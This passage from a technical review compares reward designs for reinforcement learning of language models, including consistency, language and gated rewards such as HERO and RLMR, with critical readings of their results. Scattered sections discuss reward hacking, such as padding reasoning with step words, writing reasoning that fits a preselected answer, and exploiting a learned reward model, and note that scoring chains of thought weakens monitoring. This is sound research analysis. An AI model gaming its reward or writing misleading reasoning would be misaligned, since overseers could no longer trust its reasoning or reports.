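The weights are fixed, non-negative and add up to at most 1, but the main text leaves their values as symbols. For numerical answers, the correctness component is

$$R_{\text{correct}} = a\,e^{-\epsilon} + \frac{b}{1+|\Delta|} + c\,\mathbf{1}(|\Delta|<1)$$

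where $\epsilon$ is the relative error and $\Delta$ is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the given and correct answers. The last term is a bonus for coming within a factor of ten. If the correct price of the pens is €8, an answer of €6 earns at least 78% of the full score. For answers in words, the component measures text similarity and word overlap instead.

The likelihood component rewards text that a language model finds probable:

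$$R_{\text{perp}} = w_f e^{-\ell_{\text{full}}/\tau_f} + w_r e^{-\ell_{\text{reason}}/\tau_r} + w_a e^{-\ell_{\text{ans}}/\tau_a}$$

Each $\ell$ is the normalised log-loss of either the whole response, the reasoning or the answer, and each $\tau$ sets how fast the credit falls as the loss grows. Reasoning quality is $w_L L + w_S S + w_M M$, a weighted average of scores for length, words that mark steps, and mathematical symbols.

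In the discussion, Sahoo describes the consistency component as comparing the last number in the reasoning with the answer. But the printed formula uses the symbols for the given and correct answers, which would make this a second correctness score. The component gives one fixed score if two numbers match, another if they differ, and a third if only one of the two items is a number. For text, it gives 0 if the similarity is below 0.2, 0.5 if it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and 1 if it is higher.

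Only the likelihood component needs a language model. The study therefore mostly compares a strict rule with lenient ones, and it does not test a trained judge of reasoning.

The two hybrid rewards shift gradually from one reward to the other:

$$R_{\text{hybrid}}(t) = w_{\text{hard}}(t)\,R_{\text{hard}} + \big(1 - w_{\text{hard}}(t)\big)\,R_{\text{cont}}$$

In the continuous-to-hard version, $w_{\text{hard}}$ is 0 until step 50, rises linearly as $(t-50)/100$, and stays at 1 from step 150. The other version uses the same schedule in reverse.

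Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, updating only a small set of added parameters. Each step used four responses to one prompt from a training set of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The table gives the results on 100 test problems. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability, and stability is $1/(1+\mathrm{Var}(R))$.

| Reward | Accuracy | Perplexity | Stability | Average reward |
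|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 2.18 | 0.862 | 0.287 |
| Continuous | 28% | 2.28 | 0.911 | 0.589 |
| Continuous to hard | 33% | 2.25 | 0.755 | 0.588 |
| Hard to continuous | 33% | 2.19 | 0.904 | 0.589 |

According to the paper's abstract, the hybrid rewards improved convergence speed and stability over both the hard and the continuous reward. In the table, however, the continuous reward has the highest stability and one of the hybrids has the lowest. Both hybrids and the continuous reward reached their best accuracy at step 4, and the hard reward reached its best at step 5.

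The stability measure unfairly favors a graded reward that gives most responses similar scores, because such a reward has a low variance whether or not training goes well. A reward between 0 and 1 also has a variance of at most 0.25, so its stability can't be below 0.8. The reported 0.755 must come from some other quantity, perhaps the "accumulated rewards" the paper mentions.

The 12-point gap in accuracy between the hard and continuous rewards is about 1.8 standard errors, and the 7-point gap between the hard reward and the hybrids is about one. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test problems. Sahoo used a single random seed, so they don't include variation between training runs. The results table also omits the starting model, so it doesn't show whether any of the four runs improved accuracy.

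Sahoo suggests that the continuous reward led the model to optimize easy components, such as low perplexity, instead of correct answers. But the model trained on that reward ended with the highest perplexity of the four. Near-full credit for near misses could also explain the lower accuracy. The study did not remove components one at a time, so it can't show how the consistency component affected accuracy.

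### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

In theory, checking only the final answer can improve a model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a version of this for GRPO. Suppose a fraction $c$ of responses contain correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $q_1$ and incorrect reasoning with probability $q_0$. The average reward for correct reasoning then exceeds the overall average by $(1-c)(q_1 - q_0)$. Training therefore reinforces correct reasoning whenever $q_1$ is greater than $q_0$, but not if the model is equally likely to answer correctly after either kind of reasoning.

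In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report measurements suggesting that this pressure can be too weak. They trained four vision-language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial questions, maths and visual puzzles, with rewards for format and correct answers. GPT-5 then judged whether the reasoning matched the final answer in about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late training. Mismatches persisted throughout and often became more common. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning.

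Cao and colleagues then trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that the reasoning supports the answer, and used that probability as a reward. On held-out examples, the classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels 87% of the time but missed 24% of the inconsistent maths responses.

They combined this reward with the task reward either as a plain sum or by normalising each reward separately within the group. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the share of inconsistent responses in brackets.

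| Test | No agreement reward | Plain sum | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 77.8% (8.1%) | 76.1% (1.2%) | 78.2% (7.4%) |
| MathVision | 13.0% (15.8%) | 14.1% (10.6%) | 17.0% (8.3%) |
| MathVista | 67.9% (9.9%) | 68.1% (0.5%) | 69.3% (6.5%) |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% (16.3%) | 75.3% (0.6%) | 76.6% (3.4%) |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% (12.5%) | 30.8% (3.3%) | 31.8% (2.5%) |

The plain sum nearly eliminated inconsistency on three of the five tests and lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 points compared with no agreement reward. Separate normalisation raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, with more than half of the gain coming from MathVision. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to late training, when responses in a group often vary little in correctness and the agreement reward dominates the sum.

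That fits the arithmetic of saturated groups, but the comparison changes both the normalisation and the coefficient on the agreement advantages. With separate normalisation, Cao and colleagues multiplied those advantages by 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the training data, which makes them a twentieth or half as large in a saturated group as under the plain sum. A run with separate normalisation and a coefficient of 1 would show how much the smaller coefficient contributed.

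Results were more mixed for the other models. Across all four models and five tests, separate normalisation raised accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons and lowered inconsistency in 17. On MathVision, it made the 2-billion-parameter model less accurate and less consistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write reasoning too incomplete to be worth scoring.

More agreement doesn't have to mean more correct answers. In a separate breakdown of the 7-billion-parameter model's MathVision responses, the share that were consistent and correct rose from 9% to 15%, while the share that were consistent and wrong rose from 30% to 54%. (The breakdown seems to count inconsistency differently, since it classes 61% of the baseline's responses as inconsistent, compared with 15.8% in the table.)

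The choice of judge also affected accuracy. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini for the spatial questions, inconsistency fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3%. Accuracy without an agreement reward was 77.8%.

Some developers reward agreement only when the answer is correct, to avoid rewarding consistent wrong answers. *R1-Reward* (2025) multiplies the result reward by $1 + 0.5 \times \text{consistency}$, where a language model judges consistency, and adds half the format reward. Before the format term, the pens response with the unsupported answer of €8 then gets 1, while the one with the consistent answer of €6 gets 0. *OS-Oracle* (2025), which covers models that judge actions in graphical interfaces, instead adds agreement as a separate weighted term, scored by both rules and a model.

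Chen and colleagues tried several conditional rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had to choose the next action in a video. Their main method, GRPO-CARE, uses a slowly updated copy of the model to estimate how likely the answer is, given the question and the written reasoning. A correct response gets a bonus of 0.5 if that likelihood is near or above the average for correct responses in its group. The table compares GRPO-CARE with other rewards, with consistency judged by GPT-4.1.

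| Training | Familiar settings | New kitchens | New settings and tasks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward, KL penalty | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| Answer reward, no KL penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Plus bonus graded by likelihood | 56.6% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Plus bonus if the copy regenerates a correct answer | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| Plus fixed bonus above a threshold (GRPO-CARE) | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

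Chen and colleagues report that their method raised consistency by 24.5 points over ordinary GRPO. About half of that gain came from removing the KL penalty. Compared with a run that also lacked the penalty, the bonus added 12.4 points of consistency and about 2 points of accuracy. Each of the three accuracy gains is only about one standard error. The reward that produced the most consistent reasoning lowered accuracy slightly on all three tests.

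### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek introduced a language reward because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained only on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, and DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards.

DeepSeek tested the effect of a language consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, language consistency got steadily worse during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths performance was comparable and coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people found the output more readable.

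Such a mild reward plausibly reduces performance only slightly. If half the responses in a group are correct, the share of target-language words has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated, the language reward has an effective weight of about 1%. It still determines the advantages in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the finished DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages. The paper also found that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so forcing a model to reason in the user's language can reduce its performance.

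Rewarding a model for reasoning in the problem's language limits its accuracy more when it reasons much better in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models on translated maths problems with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose by 17 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from about 83% to 0.3%. English attempts succeeded more often, so training reinforced them. A language reward almost completely prevented the switch to English but reduced the gain in accuracy. When the same model was trained in Japanese without a language reward, 96% of its words stayed Japanese, but its accuracy rose by only 6.6 points.

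Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, combined a language rule with a learned judge. Their models, called M-Thinker, started from versions of Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They used four rewards:

- Format is 0 if the response has the required structure and −1 otherwise.
- Language is 0 if a detector finds only the prompt's language in both the reasoning and the answer, and −1 otherwise.
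- Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Alignment, from 0 to 1, is a judge's estimate of how far the intermediate results match those in the model's own correct English solution.

A response that fails on format or language gets a total reward of −1. Any other response gets accuracy × (1 + alignment), so a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets between 1 and 2.

After a short stage of supervised training, Zhang and colleagues trained their models with reinforcement learning in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They tested the models on 374 maths problems in each language and averaged four evaluations. The table shows the smaller model's results after the first round of reinforcement learning, averaged over the five training languages. The last column counts only correct answers given entirely in the right language.

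| Training | Right language | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 99.2% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Without alignment | 99.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Without language | 0% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Without alignment or language | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Without the supervised stage | 99.2% | 33.6% | 33.4% |
| Without selecting problems of suitable difficulty | 99.7% | 33.9% | 33.7% |
| English solutions from another dataset | 99.8% | 33.7% | 33.7% |

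Requiring the right language lowered this model's accuracy by 14.6 points, because without that rule it reasoned in English. The alignment reward recovered 3.9 points. Without the language rule, the alignment reward added only 0.2 points, as expected if it helps by carrying English solutions over into other languages. A second round of training raised accuracy to 42.7%, but the runs without the language rule had no second round.

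The alignment reward also depended on a strong judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, 36.9% of answers across ten languages were both correct and in the right language. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure was 32.9%, lower than the 34.4% without the alignment reward.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a weighted sum, with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never used the right language in any of the five training languages, while the 7-billion-parameter model used it 76% of the time. Under these weights, switching to English increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1/0.9, or 11 percentage points. A rough estimate of that increase is the gap between the answer-only run and M-Thinker after one round, which is 14 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one.

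For the larger model, the gap was widest in Korean, at 13 points, and Korean was the only training language it stopped using. But the smaller model also stopped using Portuguese, where the gap was 7 points, so the reward weights don't fully explain which languages the models stopped using. The smaller model rarely used the right language before training, so GRPO had few such responses to reinforce.

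### Does the scored reasoning guide the answer?

A reward for reasoning scores the written text, which may not be what produced the answer. A model can raise its agreement score by deriving its answer from the written steps, or by choosing an answer first and then writing steps that fit it. Training could therefore teach it to write reasoning that scores well but has little influence on the answer. Sahoo points out that a model can game a reward for structured reasoning by inserting words such as "first" and "second" without any logic to connect them.

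One example that Cao and colleagues present as a success raises the same doubt. The question was whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. The baseline model wrote that the cone looked smaller and was therefore farther away, then correctly answered that the cone was closer. After training with the agreement reward, the model still wrote that the cone looked smaller, but concluded from the cone's size and position that it was closer. The reasoning matches the answer, but looking smaller is poor evidence that an object is closer.

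This particularly matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought. If training has rewarded reasoning for looking acceptable, acceptable-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show the chain of thought to automated graders during reinforcement learning. That practice would exclude Cao and colleagues' classifier and Zhang and colleagues' judge, since both score the reasoning.

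In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to limit interference with the underlying reasoning, but applied the safety reward to both the reasoning and the summary.

Leaving the reasoning unscored causes problems too. Training that rewarded only the answer produced English reasoning for Ukrainian prompts, and reasoning that pointed to a different answer from the one given. Neither helps a reader much in checking the answer. In the PuzzleVQA tests, Cao and colleagues' agreement reward cut the share of correct answers with inconsistent reasoning from 12.9% to 2.9%, without lowering accuracy. Rewarding the model for reasoning in the right language is also less risky than judging the content of its reasoning, because a language rule restricts which words the model uses and gives it little reason to hide a particular line of thought.

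Some rewards test whether the reasoning leads to the answer, rather than only comparing the two. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, keeps the model's original reasoning and checks whether the model still reaches the same answer. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on maths. Chen and colleagues similarly use likelihood estimates to measure whether the reasoning makes the answer more probable. But reasoning that states the answer in its last line can pass both checks even if the derivation is bad.

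A more direct test is to change an early step and let the model continue from there. If someone changes the price in the pens response from €2 to €5 a pack and the model still answers €8, its answer did not depend on the written calculation.

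## Is it better to let the rule gate the learned reward than to add the two?

Some of the rewards for consistent reasoning counted only when the answer was correct. This is an example of *gating*, in which the rule-based reward determines whether, or in what range, the learned reward counts. If the two are simply added, a charming 22-word slogan can outrank a dull one within the word limit when the learned scores are spread widely enough. A gate can prevent this whatever the scale of the learned scores.

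### How HERO sets the reward

HERO, the method of Tao and colleagues, computes the rewards for a group of responses to one maths problem in three steps. It splits the responses into those that pass the rule and those that fail. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores so that they run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest:

$$m_i = \frac{\ell_i - \min \ell}{\max \ell - \min \ell + \epsilon}$$

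Here $\ell_i$ is the learned score of response $i$, the minimum and maximum cover only responses with the same rule result, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. HERO then fits these values into one band for failures and another for passes:

$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, m_i & \text{if response } i \text{ fails} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, m_i & \text{if response } i \text{ passes} \end{cases}$$

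For problems with easily checked answers, Tao and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$. Rewards then lie between −0.05 and 0.05 for failures and between 0.95 and 1.05 for passes. For other training sets, they doubled both values to 0.1.

With the narrower bands, the short, charming bakery slogan would get 1.05 and the short, flat one 0.95. The charming slogan that breaks the limit would get 0.05 and the rambling one −0.05. Doubling the learned scores would not change these rewards. Even a reward-model score above 40, like those in the maths run that collapsed, could add at most 0.1.

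The rescaling has some odd effects. When two responses pass, they get 0.95 and 1.05 whether their learned scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. If only one response passes, it has the lowest score among the passes, so it gets 0.95 whatever its learned score. One extreme score also leaves the other passes with nearly equal rewards. For example, passes with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 40 get rewards of about 0.950, 0.953, 0.955 and 1.05.

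In the third step, HERO multiplies every reward in the group by a weight that depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's learned scores:

$$w(\sigma) = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the running average of $\sigma$, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight rises with $\sigma$. The paper's main text gives defaults of 0.5 and 2 for the weight's limits and 5 for $k$, while its appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. With the appendix's values, a group whose spread is half a point above average gets a weight of 2.9, and a group half a point below gets 0.5.

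Tao and colleagues treat a wide spread in the reward model's scores as a sign that a problem is difficult and informative. It could also mean that a few responses have started to exploit the reward model, in which case the extra weight would make the language model learn the exploit faster.

HERO is less different from adding than its design suggests. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the reward before the third step is

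$$\hat r_i = r_{\text{rule},i} + \alpha\,(2m_i - 1)$$

which is still a sum. It acts as a gate because the learned part has a limit and, for any $\alpha$ below 0.5, is too small to lift a failure above a pass.

### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B on three sets of 2,000 maths problems: easy to verify, hard to verify, and half of each. Both models first had a short stage of supervised training. Each cell below gives two averages, one over four tests with easy-to-verify answers and one over two tests with hard-to-verify answers. One of the hard-to-verify tests has about 750 textbook problems whose answers the rule could not confirm. For both of these tests, GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the reference answers.

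| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easy to verify | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker, hard to verify | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
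| OctoThinker, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in every row and the highest score in 34 of the 36 comparisons on individual tests. The largest gain was on HardVerify-Math, where Qwen scored 73.2 with HERO and 61.0 with the rule alone. The difference, about 30 of 250 problems, is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, though the paper reports no repeated training runs.

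The training curves make reward hacking an unlikely explanation for the gains on easy-to-verify problems, because adding the learned reward raised the share of training responses that passed the rule. After 300 steps, that share was about 63% in the run that used the rule alone and 75% to 78% in the HERO run.

The same curves give an idea of how noisy the scores are. At step 0, the HERO run scored 72.8% on MATH500 and the rule-only run scored 69.2%, although both started from the same model. HERO's later lead of 4 to 8 points is larger than this 3.6-point gap, but not by much.

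Tao and colleagues also took HERO apart, using Qwen and the easy-to-verify problems. The last column appears to be HardVerify-Math alone.

| Version | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify test |
|---|---|---|
| No learned scores in either band | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Learned scores among passes only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Learned scores among failures only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Full HERO, bands of ±0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
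| Bands of ±0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Bands of ±0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| Without weighting prompts by spread | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| With a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. This makes sense if some of the failures are correct answers that the rule rejected, since the reward model can at least rank those above the other failures. Ranking the failures also gives the language model something to learn from when no response passes.

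The best band width depended on the data. On the mixed problems, bands of ±0.1 did best (58.8 and 71.4), ahead of ±0.05 (56.4 and 68.8) and ±0.2 (58.1 and 69.6). Tao and colleagues explain that more groups fail entirely on such data, so the learned reward has more to contribute. I would not give much weight to gaps of 1 or 2 points here, because the version without learned scores beat the rule-only run by more than a point on both measures, even though the two should behave much alike.

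Much of HERO's advantage on the hard-to-verify tests may come from crediting correct answers that the rule rejects, and less from its graded scores. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the rule and judged each answer correct or incorrect, training on the easy-to-verify problems gave 62.5 on these tests, more than halfway from the rule's 57.1 to HERO's 66.3. With training on the mixed problems, the judge reached 63.3 and HERO 64.1.

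HERO also beat the plain mixtures of the same two rewards, but those mixtures may have used the reward model's raw scores. If so, the comparison changed both the scale of the learned reward and the way the two rewards were combined. The missing control is a sum in which the learned score is rescaled over the whole group and can add at most 0.1. Like HERO, this sum would rank every pass above every failure. If it matched HERO's results, the benefit would come from limiting the learned score, and splitting the responses by the rule would add nothing.

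### Does the narrow band restrain the learned reward?

When all the responses in a group fail, or all pass, HERO's reward is a linear function of the learned score. If training then divides by the group's standard deviation, the width of the band cancels, as a weight does in any saturated group, and the advantages are exactly those from training on the reward model alone. The band would limit the learned reward only in groups with both passes and failures, where the rule already dominates. With four passes out of eight and evenly spaced learned scores, the learned part has an effective weight of 0.6% for bands of ±0.05 and 8% for bands of ±0.2.

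The prompt weight would cancel out of the advantages too, because it multiplies both the standard deviation and each reward's deviation from the mean by the same number.

Whether this happened depends on the version of GRPO, and the HERO paper does not specify it. Tao and colleagues describe GRPO in words and name the training library, verl, but never state whether they divided by the standard deviation. Their ablations give conflicting hints:

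- Weighting prompts raised the hard-to-verify score by 3.8 points. If they divided, this must be chance, or else they applied the weight to the advantages after normalisation. Their heading for this step speaks of reweighting advantages, although the formula multiplies the reward.
- Adding learned scores raised the hard-to-verify score by 11 points. If they did not divide, a saturated group with evenly spaced scores would produce advantages only about a fifteenth as large as a group with four passes out of eight, before the prompt weight. An effect of 11 points from such small updates would be surprising.

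A developer can preserve the band's effect by subtracting the group mean and then either not dividing or dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The prompt weight works with either method, and also with ordinary GRPO if it multiplies the advantages.

The choice matters most on hard-to-verify problems, where many groups contain no pass. Training on the reward model alone eventually destroyed the policy's accuracy on such problems. With division, HERO would produce the same updates as the reward model alone in every all-failing group, so the gate would not protect the policy there. After training on these problems, HERO also scores much closer to the reward model alone, at 56.8 and 56.5, than it does after training on easy-to-verify ones.

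### A penalty that pushes violations below the average

RLMR, Liao and colleagues' method for creative writing, subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the writing score of each response that breaks a constraint and leaves the other scores unchanged. It sets $\delta$ separately for each group of responses, so that even the best-written response that breaks a constraint scores below the group mean and gets a negative advantage.

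Suppose a group has $n$ responses with writing scores that add up to $S$. Of these, $k$ violate a constraint, and the best of the violations scores $v$. The penalties lower the mean to $(S - k\delta)/n$. To put the best violation at least a margin $\gamma$ below that mean requires

$$v - \delta \;\le\; \frac{S - k\delta}{n} - \gamma$$

Multiplying by $n$ and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

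$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n(v + \gamma) - S}{n - k}$$

In the paper's example, three responses have scores that add up to 19. One of them scores 8 but violates a constraint, and the penalty must put its score below the mean by a margin of at least 1. The smallest sufficient penalty is (3 × (8 + 1) − 19)/2 = 4, which lowers that response's score to 4 and the mean to 5.

This guarantee is weaker than HERO's because RLMR puts every violation below the mean, but not necessarily below every compliant response. In the example, the scores of the two compliant responses add up to 11. If they were 9 and 2, the final rewards would be 9 and 2 for the compliant responses and 4 for the violation, and training would suppress the badly written compliant response about three times as strongly as the violation.

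On the other hand, a lone compliant response gets a very large advantage. Suppose seven of eight responses violate a constraint and score 8, while the one that complies scores 6. The penalty is at least 10, which lowers the violating responses' scores to −2 or below. The compliant response gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, even though the writing model gave it the lowest score.

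The formula fails when every response violates a constraint, because $n - k$ is then zero. An equal penalty on all responses lowers the mean by the same amount, so the highest-scoring response stays above the mean however large the penalty. Liao and colleagues drop these groups and sample new prompts. They also drop groups in which all the rewards are very high or very low.

### RLMR against equal weights

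As a baseline, Liao and colleagues scaled the writing score to between 0 and 1 and averaged it with the pass/fail result. In the table, "without resampling" refers to the paper's version of RLMR without DAPO, which most likely means that groups were not dropped and replaced.

| Model and method | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, equal weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
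| Qwen2.5-32B, RLMR without resampling | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, equal weights | 6.43 | 10.22% | 74.78% | 85.58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, RLMR | 7.81 | 17.18% | 80.21% | 87.79% |
| Qwen3-8B, equal weights | 7.61 | 26.64% | 77.16% | 83.14% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMR | 8.13 | 31.69% | 82.01% | 86.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, equal weights | 5.68 | 1.46% | 53.91% | 56.38% |
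| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RLMR | 7.41 | 3.57% | 52.35% | 60.94% |

RLMR did better in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models, on both writing quality and constraints. This is the broadest evidence that a gate can beat a fixed sum.

The penalty accounts for only part of RLMR's advantage over equal weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, RLMR without resampling closed about a quarter of the gap between equal weights and full RLMR on WritingBench, and a little over half on WriteEval. On IFEval it did slightly better than full RLMR. The rest of the gain in writing quality came with resampling, which changes the choice of groups. A developer could also combine resampling with a plain sum.

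The equal-weight baseline was already close to a gate. With the writing score between 0 and 1, a response that violates a constraint can't outrank a compliant one, because passing adds as much as the whole range of writing scores. But a violation can still score above the group mean. Suppose six violations have a writing score of 0.3, a seventh has 0.9, and the only compliant response has 0.5. The seventh violation gets a reward of 0.45 against a group mean of 0.26, so training reinforces it, whereas RLMR would suppress it. The baseline presumably also learned from groups in which every response violated a constraint, where the writing score alone decides the advantages.

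Human raters also preferred RLMR, but the margin is less clear. They compared responses to 200 WriteEval prompts and judged RLMR's better overall in 45.5% of comparisons with the model trained only on writing quality and 33.5% of comparisons with the equal-weight model. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches the 45.5% result if every remaining comparison with the writing-quality model counts as half a win.

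### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

A simpler gate withholds one reward until another reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues recommend gating when a model can earn one reward much more easily than the other. Both rewards in their maths test were rules, one for correctness and one for keeping within a length limit. If only correct answers can earn the length reward and the weights are equal, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct answer over the limit gets 1, and a correct answer within it gets 2.

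When the model can't solve a problem and every answer in the group is wrong, the plain sum still trains it to be brief, even though longer reasoning might help most on these problems. With the condition, all the answers get 0 and cause no update.

For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only the 57.7% exceeds the model's accuracy before training, which was 55.4%. The share of overlong AIME responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO, both far below the 85.6% before training. Average accuracy over all five maths tests stayed at 68.3% under GRPO and rose by about 1.5 points under GDPO. Under GRPO, the condition therefore lengthened responses but improved accuracy mainly on AIME, the hardest test.

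The evidence for gating is weaker when the gated reward is learned. Pyatkin and colleagues used a conditional bonus and lost much of the gain in constraint-following, though Zhang and colleagues used a language gate that worked where their weighted sum failed.

### What each gate does with each group

The three designs differ most when every response fails. The table assumes equal weights and a learned reward between 0 and 1 for the conditioned reward.

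| Group | HERO | RLMR | Conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses fail | The learned score ranks them | Dropped | All tie, no update |
| Some pass | Every pass ranks above every failure | Every failure falls below the mean | Every pass ranks above every failure, and failures tie |
| All responses pass | The learned score ranks them | The learned score ranks them, unless all scores are extreme | The learned score ranks them |

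When every response in a group fails the rule, the developer can either let the model learn nothing from that group or trust the learned reward without a check. The better choice depends on why the responses fail. If the rule often rejects correct answers, the learned score can recover some of them. If the task is too hard for the model, ranking its failures can train it to exploit the reward model.

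### When the rule is wrong or too strict

A gate makes the rule's errors harder to correct. On HardVerify-Math, the better rule in Tao and colleagues' comparison missed nearly a third of the correct answers. Suppose eight responses are all correct, but the rule accepts only two. With bands of ±0.05 and evenly spaced learned scores among the other six, HERO gives the highest-scored rejected answer an advantage of −0.46 and the lowest −0.69. The reward model can make a rejected answer's advantage less negative, but it can't make it positive unless the rule rejects the whole group. RLMR is designed to make the advantage of every rejected response negative, however highly the writing reward model scores it. If the two rewards were simply added, a high enough learned score could outweigh the rule's rejection.

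Tao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They tested HERO only on maths because maths has precise rules, and they do not claim that its current form works for open-ended writing.

Wrongly accepted responses are also a problem. In the earlier example of keyword stuffing, stuffed responses pass 90% of the time and natural ones 60%. Suppose the learned score always puts stuffed responses at the bottom of their band and natural ones at the top. HERO then gives stuffed responses an average reward of $0.9 - \alpha$ and natural ones $0.6 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, these averages are 0.85 and 0.65, so stuffed responses still earn a higher reward. Natural responses earn more only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.15. The width of the band therefore acts as a weight that a developer still has to choose.

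A strict gate can also leave a model with little to learn from early in training. RLMR's check passes a response only if it meets every constraint. If a prompt has five constraints and the model meets each one independently 60% of the time, only 8% of responses pass, and about 52% of groups of eight contain no pass at all. At a pass rate of 2%, 85% of groups contain no pass, so a developer who drops them has to generate nearly seven groups for each usable one. The remaining prompts are those the model can already handle some of the time.

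Giving credit for each constraint met would ease this problem. Liao and colleagues decided against it because, they argued, meeting some of the constraints in creative writing is as useless as meeting none. One of their own examples suggests otherwise. The doctor's letter that left out a required sentence scored 3 points, while the equal-weight model's letter, which included every required sentence but was formulaic, scored 2.

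## Can the weights be adjusted during training?

A gate limits how much the learned reward can count, but its settings usually stay fixed throughout training, while the model changes a great deal. A balance that works when the model fails the rule-based check nine times in ten may not work once it nearly always passes.

Some methods vary the balance during training. RLMR sets a new penalty for each group, MO-GRPO rescales each reward by its current spread, and Sahoo's hybrid rewards shift from one reward to the other on a fixed schedule. Other methods change the weights in response to the rewards the model receives.

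The main argument for adjusting the weights during training is that models learn some rewards faster than others. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained a small model with GRPO to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. The format reward stayed near zero while the correctness reward was rising, and began to climb only after correctness levelled off around step 25 to 30. Once nearly all responses get similar correctness scores, the remaining differences in those scores may be mostly noise, which competes with the more useful differences in format.

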